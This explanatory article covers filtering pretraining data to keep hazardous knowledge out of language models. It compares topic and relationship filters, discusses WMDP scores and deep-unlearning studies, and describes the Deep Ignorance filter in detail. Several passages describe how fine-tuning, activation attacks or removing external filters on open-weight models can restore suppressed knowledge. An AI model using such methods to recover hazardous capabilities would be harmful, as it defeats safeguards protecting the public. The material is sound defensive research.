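# Filtering training data by meaning to keep harmful knowledge out of language models

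## Relationship filters and topic filters

A large language model gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, in which it learns to predict text from a very large corpus. For example, a model can better predict the next word after "The Polish government, which sits in" if it has learned from earlier text that Poland's capital is Warsaw. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to improve such predictions. The model learns any dangerous information in the corpus the same way.

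Pretraining data filtering means deleting some of the training text before training starts, so that the model never learns the unwanted part. Developers have recently had more reason to consider it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

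The more familiar safeguards work on a model that already has the knowledge. A developer can train it to refuse certain requests, screen its inputs and outputs, or apply "unlearning", which is further training that aims to erase particular knowledge. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) note in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that it can be hard for unlearning to remove harmful content without impairing other abilities. The suppressed knowledge also tends to come back. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that several hundred steps or fewer of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset) consistently undo existing defences against tampering, whereas their own filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps.

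This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone who downloads a model can trivially switch off any filter outside it. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* post goes a little further, arguing that suppression after training is plausible only where people reach the model through interfaces that the developer monitors.

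In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) object to filtering because users may restore the hazardous knowledge by fine-tuning, and because most users have no say over the training data. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer may not discover a bad filter until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

Filtering also removes useful text, and how much depends on what the filter targets. A topic filter removes text because of its subject matter, while a relationship filter removes text because it states or implies a particular relationship between concepts. Suppose, for example, that the target knowledge (whatever the developer wants to keep out of the model) is the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. A topic filter could delete everything about European geography, including text about rivers, borders and railways. A relationship filter would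 try to delete only the passages that state or imply that Warsaw is the capital.

### Stated and learned relationships

Researchers usually write a relationship as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Warsaw, capital of, Poland). The same two concepts can be related in many ways, so much of a triple's meaning depends on the relation. For example, (Warsaw, largest city in, Poland) is a different fact, and someone could want to keep it while blocking the first.

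A relationship is stated if some passage in the training data expresses it, and learned if the trained model can use it, whether or not any passage stated it. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, give a workable test for learning. For the triple (France, capital city, Paris), they prompt the model with "The capital city of France is" and count the fact as learned if the model picks Paris from a list of candidates.

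A filter deletes text that states a relationship in order to keep the model from learning it. The model may still learn the relationship if the filter misses some passages. Even if the filter misses none, the model may piece the relationship together from text that never states it. For example, it might infer that Warsaw is the capital of Poland from text that gives Warsaw addresses for foreign embassies and the Polish parliament. Casper and colleagues describe a "surprising ability" of language models to infer general knowledge from its constituent parts, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that some early models gained knowledge that did not seem to be in their training data.

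Even stated relationships are not easy to find. The usual shortcut is to look for co-occurrence, where both concepts appear in the same sentence or document. Nadkarni and colleagues call it an effective proxy but warn of spurious matches, since many documents mention Paris and France without saying that Paris is the capital. Co-occurrence can also miss passages that reveal the fact without naming both concepts.

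### Three filters on one passage

Take this passage, from an imaginary cooking blog:

> My grandmother's dumplings need a night in the fridge. She learned the recipe in Warsaw, where she moved at nineteen because she wanted to live in the Polish capital, and she never wrote it down.

The developer still wants to keep (Warsaw, capital of, Poland) out of the model.

A word list takes the least compute. Suppose the list contains "Warsaw", "Poland" and "capital city", and the filter flags any document with at least two of these terms. (The word list in *Deep Ignorance* also requires two; Chen and colleagues tried one that measures how densely the listed names occur.) The blog post contains only "Warsaw", so the post and the fact it states stay in the corpus. Adding "Polish" to the list would catch this post, but it would also flag every page that mentions Warsaw and Polish food.

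A topic filter typically relies on a classifier, a smaller model trained on labelled examples to recognise a subject. If the subject is European geography, the classifier will most likely give a dumpling recipe a low score, so the recipe again stays in the training data. If the developer widens the subject to "anything about Poland", the filter removes the recipe, but it also removes passages about Chopin and the Polish football league.

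A relationship filter has to identify "the Polish capital" as Warsaw and detect that the sentence therefore implies the triple. It would flag the passage, even though the passage is about food and contains few of the words on the list. It would keep a sentence like "The train from Warsaw to Kraków crosses southern Poland", which the word list flags and a geography filter might well remove.

The relationship filter has drawbacks. It requires something close to reading comprehension on every passage in a corpus of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). It also requires a list of relationships to look for, which a topic filter doesn't.

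### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

These filters all automatically give each text *d* a score *s*(*d*) and remove the text if its score exceeds a threshold *t*. Chen and colleagues state this rule for whole documents, but the unit can also be a paragraph or a single token. The score can be a count of listed words, a classifier's estimate that the text belongs to a topic, or an estimate that it expresses a given triple. Lowering *t* removes more of both the unwanted and the wanted text.

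Precision and recall measure how well a filter works. Precision is the share of the removed text that was target text. Low precision means over-blocking, the removal of harmless or useful text. Recall is the share of all target text that the filter removed, so low recall means that target text remains in the corpus.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that one filter from the literature had 44% precision at 98% recall and removed over 8% of the training data. At those rates, a filter that removed 8 million documents from a corpus of 100 million would remove about 3.5 million correctly and 4.5 million wrongly, and would miss roughly 72,000 that it should have removed.

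Recall over documents doesn't measure what the model ends up knowing, though. If 10,000 passages state a single fact, a filter with 98% recall leaves 200 of them, probably the oddly phrased ones. Only an experiment can show whether 200 passages are enough to teach the model the fact.

Leakage here means target knowledge that the model has or obtains despite the filter. Some of it comes from passages the filter missed. The model can also infer target knowledge from other text or get it from material a user supplies after pretraining, so leakage could in principle occur even if the filter had perfect recall.

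### WMDP, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

Researchers test whether a filter worked by questioning the finished model, but they can't responsibly publish questions on how to build weapons. Most therefore use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark introduced by Li and colleagues, which has four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The preprint of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 4,157 questions, and the conference version has 3,668. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, breaks down the 3,668 into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

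The WMDP questions deliberately leave out the dangerous material itself. Li and colleagues divide knowledge into general science that a model should keep, hazardous information that nobody should publish, and a category in between. WMDP tests this middle category by asking about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous information. The researchers hope that a model without this middle category of knowledge will also lack the hazardous information.

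Some evidence supports that hope. While writing the benchmark, Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive and kept them as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public biology ones, both before and after unlearning.

According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with misuse, but a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Random guessing on the multiple-choice questions scores 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, so a model can score well above chance without knowing any biology. They therefore built a subset of 868 questions, leaving out those that three other models had guessed from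 the answer options alone. They also built a second test in which the model can't compare the options.

A method can also do well on WMDP while over-blocking. The unlearning method that Li and colleagues published alongside the benchmark lowered one model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Within that broad test, however, results on introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply, because the method had removed related knowledge along with the knowledge it targeted.

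WMDP suits topic filters better than relationship filters. A relationship filter that worked as intended would remove only the hazardous relationships and leave their precursors and neighbours in place. This would barely change the WMDP score, because WMDP tests knowledge of those precursors and neighbours. The agreement between public and private questions doesn't help much here, since it comes from a method that erased broad areas of knowledge. Testing a relationship filter would require questions about the blocked triples themselves and about the facts right next to them.

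### Where the evidence lies

Published safety filters select text by topic or category. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent and typical example. The developer filtered out sexual and other "not safe for work" content, scrubbed personal data, and lists tailored detection of individual harms as future work. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* removes tokens instead of documents, on the grounds that unwanted tokens often sit inside otherwise harmless documents. This changes how much text is removed but does not by itself change what the filter looks for.

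Casper and colleagues conclude in a review of the field that filtering out entire domains of science or engineering can build durable safeguards into a model, while filtering out narrower science topics has not. The evidence on narrower topics is thin, because they cite only one study. Still, a single relationship is narrower than any topic, so the result is a reason to doubt relationship filters from the outset.

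Researchers have directly tested removing a relationship from training data, but with harmless facts. Nadkarni and colleagues, for instance, edited training documents in which the subject and object of a fact appeared together, then retrained the model on the altered text.

No published system appears to remove dangerous knowledge from pretraining data relationship by relationship. The closest method works after training. In *Relationship-Aware Safety Unlearning for Multimodal LLMs*, Anilkumar, Vo and colleagues (2026) note that a child and a bottle of wine are each harmless, while a child drinking wine is not. They train a small add-on to suppress the unsafe combination but preserve its parts, so that the model can still handle an adult drinking wine. They tested it on a harmless combination, a child eating a hamburger, in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. With the caption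 reworded, its similarity score with the image fell from 0.30 to −0.39, while the scores for things they wanted to keep moved by about 0.06 at most. This shows that the idea can work for one relationship and a set of synthetic images, but it is little evidence about technical know-how spread over millions of documents.

Two related papers use triples for unlearning rather than for filtering training data. *GONE* (2026) sets the task of removing a single triple from a language model without losing the neighbouring facts, using facts from the public databases Wikidata and ConceptNet. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) uses triples to map what a model knows about a concept, then erases the whole concept.

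The benchmark *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) may be the closest work in mechanism to a relationship filter, though it doesn't involve training data. Models redacted sensitive documents according to a written policy, and the results were checked against 8,053 propositions, including ones that a reader could only infer. Stronger models removed more of the sensitive propositions but still had trouble keeping the harmless ones. A relationship filter would have to do much the same job on a far larger scale.

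Laboratories may do more than they publish. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but that none had said precisely what they had removed, how, or how much.

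## Choosing which relationships to block

A relationship filter needs a list of triples to look for. Experts can list the facts they consider dangerous, but even a complete list isn't enough, because a blocked fact may follow from facts that aren't on the list. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to unlearning in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, but they don't test it.

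The developer therefore also has to decide which harmless facts to give up, and most of those will have legitimate uses.

### The closure of a set of facts

Family ties make a simple example. Suppose the corpus states (Anna, parent of, Ben), (Ben, parent of, Clara) and (Clara, parent of, David), and the target is (Anna, grandparent of, Clara). The developer deletes every passage that calls Anna Clara's grandmother. Anyone who has the remaining facts and knows what a grandparent is can still work it out, using this rule:

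(X, parent of, Y) ∧ (Y, parent of, Z) → (X, grandparent of, Z)

The sign ∧ means "and", and the letters stand for any three people.

The closure of a set of facts under a set of rules is the smallest set that contains those facts and to which the rules can add nothing. One can compute it by applying every rule wherever it fits, adding the conclusions to the set, and repeating until a round adds nothing. In the example, the first round adds (Anna, grandparent of, Clara) and (Ben, grandparent of, David). If there is also a rule that a grandparent's parent is a great-grandparent, the second round adds (Anna, great-grandparent of, David). The closure then contains the three facts in the corpus and three derived facts.

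The filter has blocked the target only if the target cannot be derived from the remaining facts. Here the developer has to delete either the fact that Anna is Ben's parent or the fact that Ben is Clara's parent. Either deletion works, but the second does more damage because it also prevents a reader from deriving that Ben is David's grandparent.

The closure contains what anyone could derive, including a user with pen and paper. A language model may or may not draw these conclusions by itself.

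### The cheapest set of cuts

Many targets can be derived from more than one set of other facts. Suppose a target has three such sets, or derivations: {a, b}, {b, c} and {d, e}. Deleting the text that states *a* would remove 2,000 useful documents, compared with 40,000 for *b*, 3,000 for *c*, 500 for *d* and 9,000 for *e*. To block the target, the developer must remove at least one fact from every derivation. There are four ways to do this without removing any fact unnecessarily.

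| Facts removed | Number of cuts | Useful documents lost |
|---|---|---|
| b, d | 2 | 40,500 |
| b, e | 2 | 49,000 |
| a, c, d | 3 | 5,500 |
| a, c, e | 3 | 14,000 |

The fewest cuts are not the cheapest. Removing *b* breaks two derivations at once, but it costs far more than removing *a* and *c* separately. This is probably common in real text, since a fact that supports many conclusions is often a basic one that appears in many useful documents. (The table simply adds the costs, which is right only if no document states two of the facts. Overlap would make some combinations cheaper.)

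Now suppose that the target also follows from {f, g}, and that nobody noticed. Both *b, d* and *a, c, d* then fail, because neither includes *f* or *g*. If the overlooked derivation were {b, f} instead, only *b, d* would still work. Cutting widely used facts such as *b* therefore gives some protection against unlisted derivations, though in this example it sacrifices about seven times as much.

Finding a new derivation can never reduce the minimum number of documents a developer must remove to block the target. Given the document counts for each cut, that minimum is at least 5,500. A developer who can't accept losing that many documents can stop looking for derivations and conclude that blocking this target would remove too much data.

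Computer scientists call this the minimum-weight hitting set problem. Given derivations *D*₁, …, *D*ₘ and a weight *w*(*x*) for each fact *x*, the task is to find a set *H* that shares at least one fact with every derivation and has the smallest total weight, Σ *w*(*x*) over the facts *x* in *H*. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Checking every subset is easy for five facts, which have 32, but 50 facts have over a quadrillion. The problem stays NP-hard even if every derivation contains exactly two facts and all facts have the same weight.

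Approximate answers are much easier to get. A simple method repeatedly removes the fact with the lowest cost per additional derivation broken. In the example, it removes *d* (500 for one derivation), then *a* (2,000 for one), then *c* (3,000 for one), and so on, which gives the lowest-cost answer. In bad cases, its total cost can exceed the lowest possible by a factor of roughly the natural logarithm of the number of derivations, or about seven for 1,000 derivations. The developer can bound this excess, but not the damage from a derivation that is missing from the list.

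### Inference control in databases

Database designers faced this problem decades ago. In a multilevel secure database, every item has a security classification, and users can see only what their clearance allows. Suppose a company hides salaries from junior staff but shows everyone's job grade. If each grade has one fixed salary and the company publishes its pay scale, a junior employee can find a colleague's salary from their grade without breaking any access rule. Researchers call such a route an inference channel. *The Inference Problem* (Farkas and Jajodia, 2002) surveys the field.

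The usual remedy is to raise the classification of some of the less sensitive data. The company could hide job grades as well as salaries, but staff who need the grades for ordinary work would then lose access to them. *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems* (Su, 1991) studies channels that arise from functional dependencies, where one attribute (such as grade) fixes another (such as salary). It proves that preventing these inferences with the least loss of information is NP-complete, so the problem belongs to the same family of hard problems as choosing the cuts above.

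*Elimination of inference channels by optimal upgrading* (Stickel, 1994) treats the task as a logic problem. It extends a standard theorem-proving procedure to search for the reclassifications with the lowest total penalty. This problem is close to the example with *a* to *e*, except that reclassification hides data from some users, while the filter deletes documents.

Somebody also has to find the inference channels. A designer can check the database's schema, its plan of tables and attributes, once and with fairly little effort, but the schema doesn't show every regularity in the data. For example, if only one employee works in the Oslo office, the average salary there is that person's salary. Checking queries as users make them can catch more, but it requires computation at every query and a record of what each user has already seen. Yip's doctoral thesis at the University of California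 at Davis describes the design of such a detector as a trade-off among soundness, completeness, efficiency and access to the database. Roughly, a detector that catches every inference tends to be slow or to obstruct legitimate users.

A developer who filters pretraining data is worse off than a database administrator in most respects. The administrator has a schema that lists the attributes, and can refuse a query or reclassify a column later. The developer has only free text and must choose once, before training, which relationships to block.

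### Deep unlearning

In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) brought the idea of closure to language models. They measured how much else must be deleted along with one fact. They tested deletion after training, so their results bear only indirectly on filtering.

Let *K* be the facts a model has learned, *R* the rules for deducing new facts, *k* the target fact, and *U* the facts that an unlearning method removes. Let Ω(*K*, *R*) be the closure of *K* under *R*, meaning *K* and everything that can be deduced from it using *R*. The method deeply unlearns *k* if *k* is not in Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*), the closure of the remaining facts. If *k* has been removed but still follows from the remaining facts, the unlearning is superficial. In one example, the target is "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross". A model that has unlearned only this fact may still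 supply that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, from which a user can deduce the target.

Wu and colleagues call a set of removals minimal if it blocks the target and no smaller part of it would do so alone. All four sets in the table above are minimal. They count every fact equally, so they don't distinguish a set that requires removing 500 documents from one that requires removing 40,000.

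Their dataset, EDU-RELAT, has 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictitious people over four generations. It also has 48 rules for deducing one family relationship from others. They fine-tuned four models on these facts, chose 55 family relationships as targets (five for each of 11 relations), and tried to remove each one separately.

To score a method, they compare the facts it removed with every minimal set they can find. Recall here is the largest share of any one minimal set that the method removed, which differs from a document filter's recall. In the example above, a method that removed only *b* would have a recall of one half, because it removed half of {b, d}. Accuracy is the share of facts outside the best-matching minimal set that remain in the model. A perfect method would score 1 on both.

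Finding the best-matching minimal set can be NP-hard, so Wu and colleagues sample minimal sets instead. Their algorithm starts from the target fact and deletes one randomly chosen fact from each combination that implies it. It then does the same for each deleted fact, since the model might otherwise derive that fact again. Finally, it restores any fact that didn't need to be deleted. Repeated runs found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets for more than half of the facts in the dataset.

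They tested four unlearning methods. Gradient ascent reverses training on the target to make it less likely. Negative preference optimization also makes the target less likely but limits how far the model drifts from the original. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model on the target until it overfits, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. "Who's Harry Potter" also uses an overfitted copy but adjusts next-token probabilities instead of weights. The figures below are each method's average accuracy at settings where recall was at least 0.8.

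| Method | GPT2-XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama2-7b | Llama3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Task vector | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

No method reached 0.8 on both measures with any model. Even at the best result, 0.77, the model lost nearly a quarter of the other facts, or about 160 out of 700, for one target. A recall of 0.8 isn't full success either, because a model that lost only four of the five facts in a minimal set could, by definition, still supply everything needed to derive the target.

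Superficial unlearning was much easier, since gradient ascent removed the target itself without a significant loss of accuracy. The damage from deep unlearning fell mostly on nearby facts. With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, accuracy stayed above 0.8 for biographical facts but was about 0.6 for family relationships.

Some of the lost accuracy probably comes from the unlearning methods and might not carry over to filtering. The methods worked from the target alone, without the rules or a list of supporting facts, and changing a model's weights to suppress one family tie easily disturbs others. A developer with a good list could filter out the supporting facts directly. But Wu and colleagues also note that deeply unlearning a single fact in their dataset can require removing more than ten. That number depends on the facts and the rules, so a filter could also have to remove that many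 for one relationship, and a real list would contain many relationships.

### Later tests of connected facts

*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) uses a dataset called Eval-DU, with 862 facts about 100 fictitious people, and marks 100 of the facts at random for removal. When the researchers wrote the facts up as text, a passage about one person was likely to contain both facts to remove and facts to keep. A filter that deleted whole passages would lose both, so how many other facts are lost with a removed fact depends partly on how writers grouped them.

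*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) treats a model's facts as correlated and held with varying confidence, and uses other language models to judge whether someone could infer the supposedly forgotten fact. By this test, standard evaluations often greatly overestimate how well unlearning worked. *GONE*, the benchmark for removing single triples, also tests for such inference by including chains of two and three steps. Its method draws a sharp boundary around the target but loses accuracy on neighbouring facts whose meaning is entangled with the target's.

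Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent and varied test in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*. They tried six unlearning methods on three models, using questions with six logical structures. In a chain question, for instance, the model has to name the continent of the country where Louis Joseph held citizenship. To answer, it must know that he was a citizen of France, but the question never mentions France. They measured forgetting as the percentage fall in the model's accuracy on each kind of question.

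The results depended heavily on the question's structure. With the task-vector method on Llama-3.1-8B, forgetting was 63.5% on chain questions but only 27.6% on backward questions, which require reasoning from a false consequence to a false premise. The gap was wider for PALU, a newer method, on Qwen3-14B. Forgetting was 80.4% on direct questions and −0.9% on backward ones, so the model answered the backward questions slightly better than before unlearning. No structure was hardest in every case. Gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B caused more forgetting on backward questions than on direct ones.

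Qian and colleagues tested something slightly different from Wu and colleagues. In EDU-RELAT, the target is a conclusion that other facts may imply. Qian and colleagues instead target an intermediate step in the reasoning, so a correct final answer suggests that the model still knows that step, although some correct answers may be guesses, since a model could pick Europe because a name sounds French. Their results are therefore better evidence about how to test for a blocked relationship than about which supporting facts to cut. A developer who asked only direct questions could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model no longer knew the relationship.

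### Separate literatures and the limits of the formal picture

In all these tests, the researchers built the chains of facts themselves, but in science a chain may exist without anyone knowing about it. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, gave the best-known example in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). Raynaud's syndrome is a condition in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. Some medical papers reported that patients with Raynaud's tended to have thicker blood, platelets that clump more readily, and blood vessels that constrict too easily. Others reported that dietary fish oil reduced all three. The two groups of papers hardly cited each other, and Swanson found no paper that combined their findings. He combined them and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

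A filter built to keep the relationship between fish oil and Raynaud's out of a 1985 corpus would have found almost nothing to delete. No passage stated the relationship, and almost no documents mentioned both terms. It could be inferred only by combining documents, through three derivations involving blood thickness, platelets and blood vessels. These derivations share no facts, so the developer would have had to make at least three separate deletions to block the inference, and each would have removed ordinary medical findings that doctors had good reason to read.

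Swanson's case also fits the formal picture badly, because that picture assumes someone knows the rules, the list of facts is complete, and the inferences are certain. None of these assumptions holds for open scientific text.

The rules of family relationships can be written down, and Wu and colleagues needed only 48. Swanson's inference was something like "if a substance counteracts the features of a disease, it may relieve the disease". Applied generally, this rule would produce a huge number of conclusions, most of them false, and a filter that tried to block them all would delete much of the medical text. To write a narrower rule, an expert would have to anticipate the particular discovery. Wu and colleagues leave to future work the case where the rules are unknown.

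Complete lists of facts are also rare. Wu and colleagues first considered using real knowledge bases, but found them too noisy and incomplete. Sometimes a database recorded that country A neighbours country B, but not that B neighbours A. Someone using that database to decide what to cut from the corpus would miss any derivation that relied on the missing fact, although the corpus might well state it. The gaps are likely to be worse for recent or specialised research, which a developer would most want to check.

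Even the family rules aren't certain outside the dataset. The rule that makes Wyatt Ross the child of Camila Flores because her husband is his father fails for stepchildren. One of the published rules even makes a man the child of his wife's parents. Uncertainty is normal in medicine. Swanson's two literatures implied a good hypothesis, that fish oil helps patients with Raynaud's, but it took an experiment to find out how far it was true. A small controlled trial by DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, published in 1989, found a benefit for patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease but not for the others.

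Database researchers ran into the same difficulty when data mining became common. Clifton (2000) observed that probabilistic inferences make sensitive data harder to protect, and proposed limiting the size of the samples people can obtain so that mining tools can't draw reliable conclusions. The comparable step for a training corpus would be to reduce the evidence for a relationship without trying to remove all of it. When inferences are uncertain, several weak derivations can together make the target likely, and removing one fact from each may still leave plenty of evidence. The developer then has to decide how confident a reader can be in the relationship while it still counts as blocked, and the hitting-set formulation doesn't include such a threshold.

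## How filters judge whole documents

The fullest published account of a safety filter is *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues released in August 2025 and published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Their filter judges whole documents by topic and targets the kind of biology knowledge that WMDP tests. A word list picks out suspicious documents with little computation, and a classifier can then examine those more closely.

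### The word list

The WMDP benchmark also comes with two collections of biomedical papers. The "forget" set has 24,453 papers on the benchmark's sensitive subjects, including papers used to write its questions. The "retain" set has 66,360 papers on general biology.

O'Brien and colleagues drew their word list from the forget set. They gave 15,231 of its papers to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model made by Meta, and had it extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. They kept other papers back for tuning and testing. Then they showed the model each term by itself and asked whether it was relevant to biological risk. They also dropped terms that were too common in general biology, keeping only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in the sensitive papers. This left 6,178 terms.

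Many of these terms are common in medical research. A random sample of 100 includes "bioinformatics", "memory B cells" and "inactivated vaccine". One such term is weak evidence of what a document is about, so the filter requires two. It finds them with a simple text search that runs on ordinary processors, and this search cleared 91.58% of the documents in the main training corpus without further review.

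### The classifier

The second stage is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. It estimates the probability that a given text contains the target knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues trained the classifier on 198,184 labelled documents, including 67,517 examples of what to remove. Only 15,231 of these examples were original papers. Dangerous knowledge on the web could also appear in a lecture or a news article, where a classifier trained only on papers might miss it. They therefore had a language model rewrite each paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article, which added 45,801 examples. The other 6,485 were mostly web pages that the word list had flagged and Llama 3.3 70B had classified as containing the target knowledge. The 130,667 examples of what to keep included general biology papers, harmless web pages,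 and texts on subjects such as economics and law.

ModernBERT can read at most 8,192 tokens at once, so the filter splits a longer document *d* into chunks *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ and scores each one separately. If *f*(*c*) is the classifier's estimate for a chunk, the rule is:

*s*(*d*) = max *f*(*c*ⱼ) over all chunks *j*; remove *d* if *s*(*d*) > 0.0105

One chunk with an estimated probability of just over 1% is therefore enough to remove the whole document. O'Brien and colleagues chose this threshold because it removed about 5% of the documents in the second part of their training data. They accepted losing a lot of harmless text in order to miss as little harmful text as possible. With a threshold of 50%, the two stages together removed only 0.94% of the main corpus.

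### How much the filters removed, and what they cost

The main training corpus was 500 billion tokens of English web text, in about 410 million documents. A shorter final stage, called "annealing", used 50 billion tokens of better and more specialised text, in about 89 million documents. Academic text made up 30% of the annealing data.

O'Brien and colleagues focus on two versions of the filter. The strong filter uses only the word list and removes every document it flags. The weak filter does the same to the main corpus, but during annealing it keeps flagged documents that the classifier clears.

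| Filter | Main corpus removed | Annealing data removed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8.42% (word list alone) | 9.36% (word list alone) |
| Weak | 8.42% (word list alone) | 4.96% (word list, then classifier) |

The word list removed about 34.5 million documents from the main corpus. In the annealing data it flagged about 8.3 million, and the classifier restored nearly half of them. O'Brien and colleagues used restored documents to replace the removed ones and keep the amount of scientific text roughly the same.

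Building the two-stage filter and running it on both parts of the data took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² needed to train one model. Rewriting papers as lectures, exams and articles took half of that, and a developer has to do it only once. Scoring the documents took about 0.25% of the computation needed for training.

Filtering used a little more chip time than these percentages suggest. The run occupied 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, or nearly 2,900 chip-hours, which is almost a fifth of the roughly 15,600 needed to train a model. The chips probably spent much of that time waiting for data, so a better-engineered run could be considerably faster.

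### Testing the filtered models

To test the filters, O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on the original data and on the filtered versions. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The runs on filtered data used some documents twice to reach that total. The compute contract for these training runs was $476,000.

On all of WMDP's biology questions, the unfiltered model scored 52.8% and the strongly filtered one 39.9%, still well above chance. But many of the questions can be guessed from the answer options alone. O'Brien and colleagues gave three models only the options, and each scored between 50% and 55%. There were 405 questions that all three got right. The strongly filtered model answered 49.1% of those correctly, but only 34.7% of the other 868. The guessable questions therefore made the filter look less effective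 than it was.

Leaving out the 405 questions isn't a perfect correction, because some of them probably do test knowledge. A model with knowledge of biology can sometimes pick the one true statement out of four without being given the question.

In the second test, which hides the options, the researchers calculate how likely the model is to continue the question with each answer. For "What is the capital of Poland?", they would compute a score for "Warsaw", another for "Kraków", and so on. The score for an answer *a* with tokens *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ is its average log-probability:

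score(*a*) = (1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*a*ᵢ | question, *a*₁, …, *a*ᵢ₋₁)

Dividing by *n* keeps short answers from scoring higher merely because they are short. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. This method works for 1,076 of the questions. The others make sense only when the options are shown, for example because one of the answers is "Both A and D".

The table gives results for every combination of filters. The last column is the average of four general benchmarks: MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and three tests of common sense and reading.

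| Main corpus | Annealing data | Multiple choice (868) | No options shown (1,076) | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list (strong filter) | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list (weak filter) | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

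Without the answer options, all four filtered models scored about the same as random guessing. On multiple choice, they scored around 10 points above chance. Either they retained some of the knowledge, or they were using clues that still remained in the answer options of the 868 questions.

The differences between the filters are too small to rank them. With 868 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and O'Brien and colleagues appear to have trained only one model per combination. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models is much larger than this error.

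The weak filter probably did no large damage to the model's general abilities, but there isn't good evidence that it improved them. Nearly all of the apparent improvement comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the score rose from 47.1% to 54.1%. In a separate experiment, O'Brien and colleagues report 51.9% on LAMBADA for what seems to be the same unfiltered model, so this benchmark is probably noisy. On MMLU, the model scored 44.8% with the weak filter and 44.9% without a filter.

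O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filter had removed so many exam-like documents that the models were simply bad at taking tests. They fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on 98,764 multiple-choice examples from other subjects. Both improved by about two points on the 868 biology questions, so the gap between them barely changed.

One reason to be careful about applying these results to other filters is that the models were weak for their size. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is slightly larger but had far more training, scores 64.6% on the 868 questions, against 43% for the unfiltered model here. This experiment doesn't show whether the same filter would keep a much stronger model near chance.

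The second is that the filter's word list and many of its classifier's examples came from the same collection of papers as the WMDP test questions. A developer who wants to block knowledge for which no such collection exists would have to assemble one, and might do it less well.

### Fine-tuning and open-book questions

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been filtered out. They fine-tuned each model on the forget set in four separate runs, two that adjusted all the weights and two that trained a small add-on. Each run went through the set twice, for a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. According to their comparison, the longest earlier test of this kind on a language model with at least a billion parameters ran for 3,000 steps.

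Models trained on the filtered data resisted fine-tuning better than models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text on a forbidden subject. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking, but the filtered models still lacked the forbidden knowledge after the same training. The filtered models were less resistant to only one attack, which changed a model's internal activity directly and worked only on the multiple-choice questions.

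Ten thousand steps is still not very many. Each of these attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good text to train on. The WMDP team reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and questions, and truly hazardous material might be harder to gather. This argument is plausible but untested, because nobody has measured how much effort gathering that material would take.

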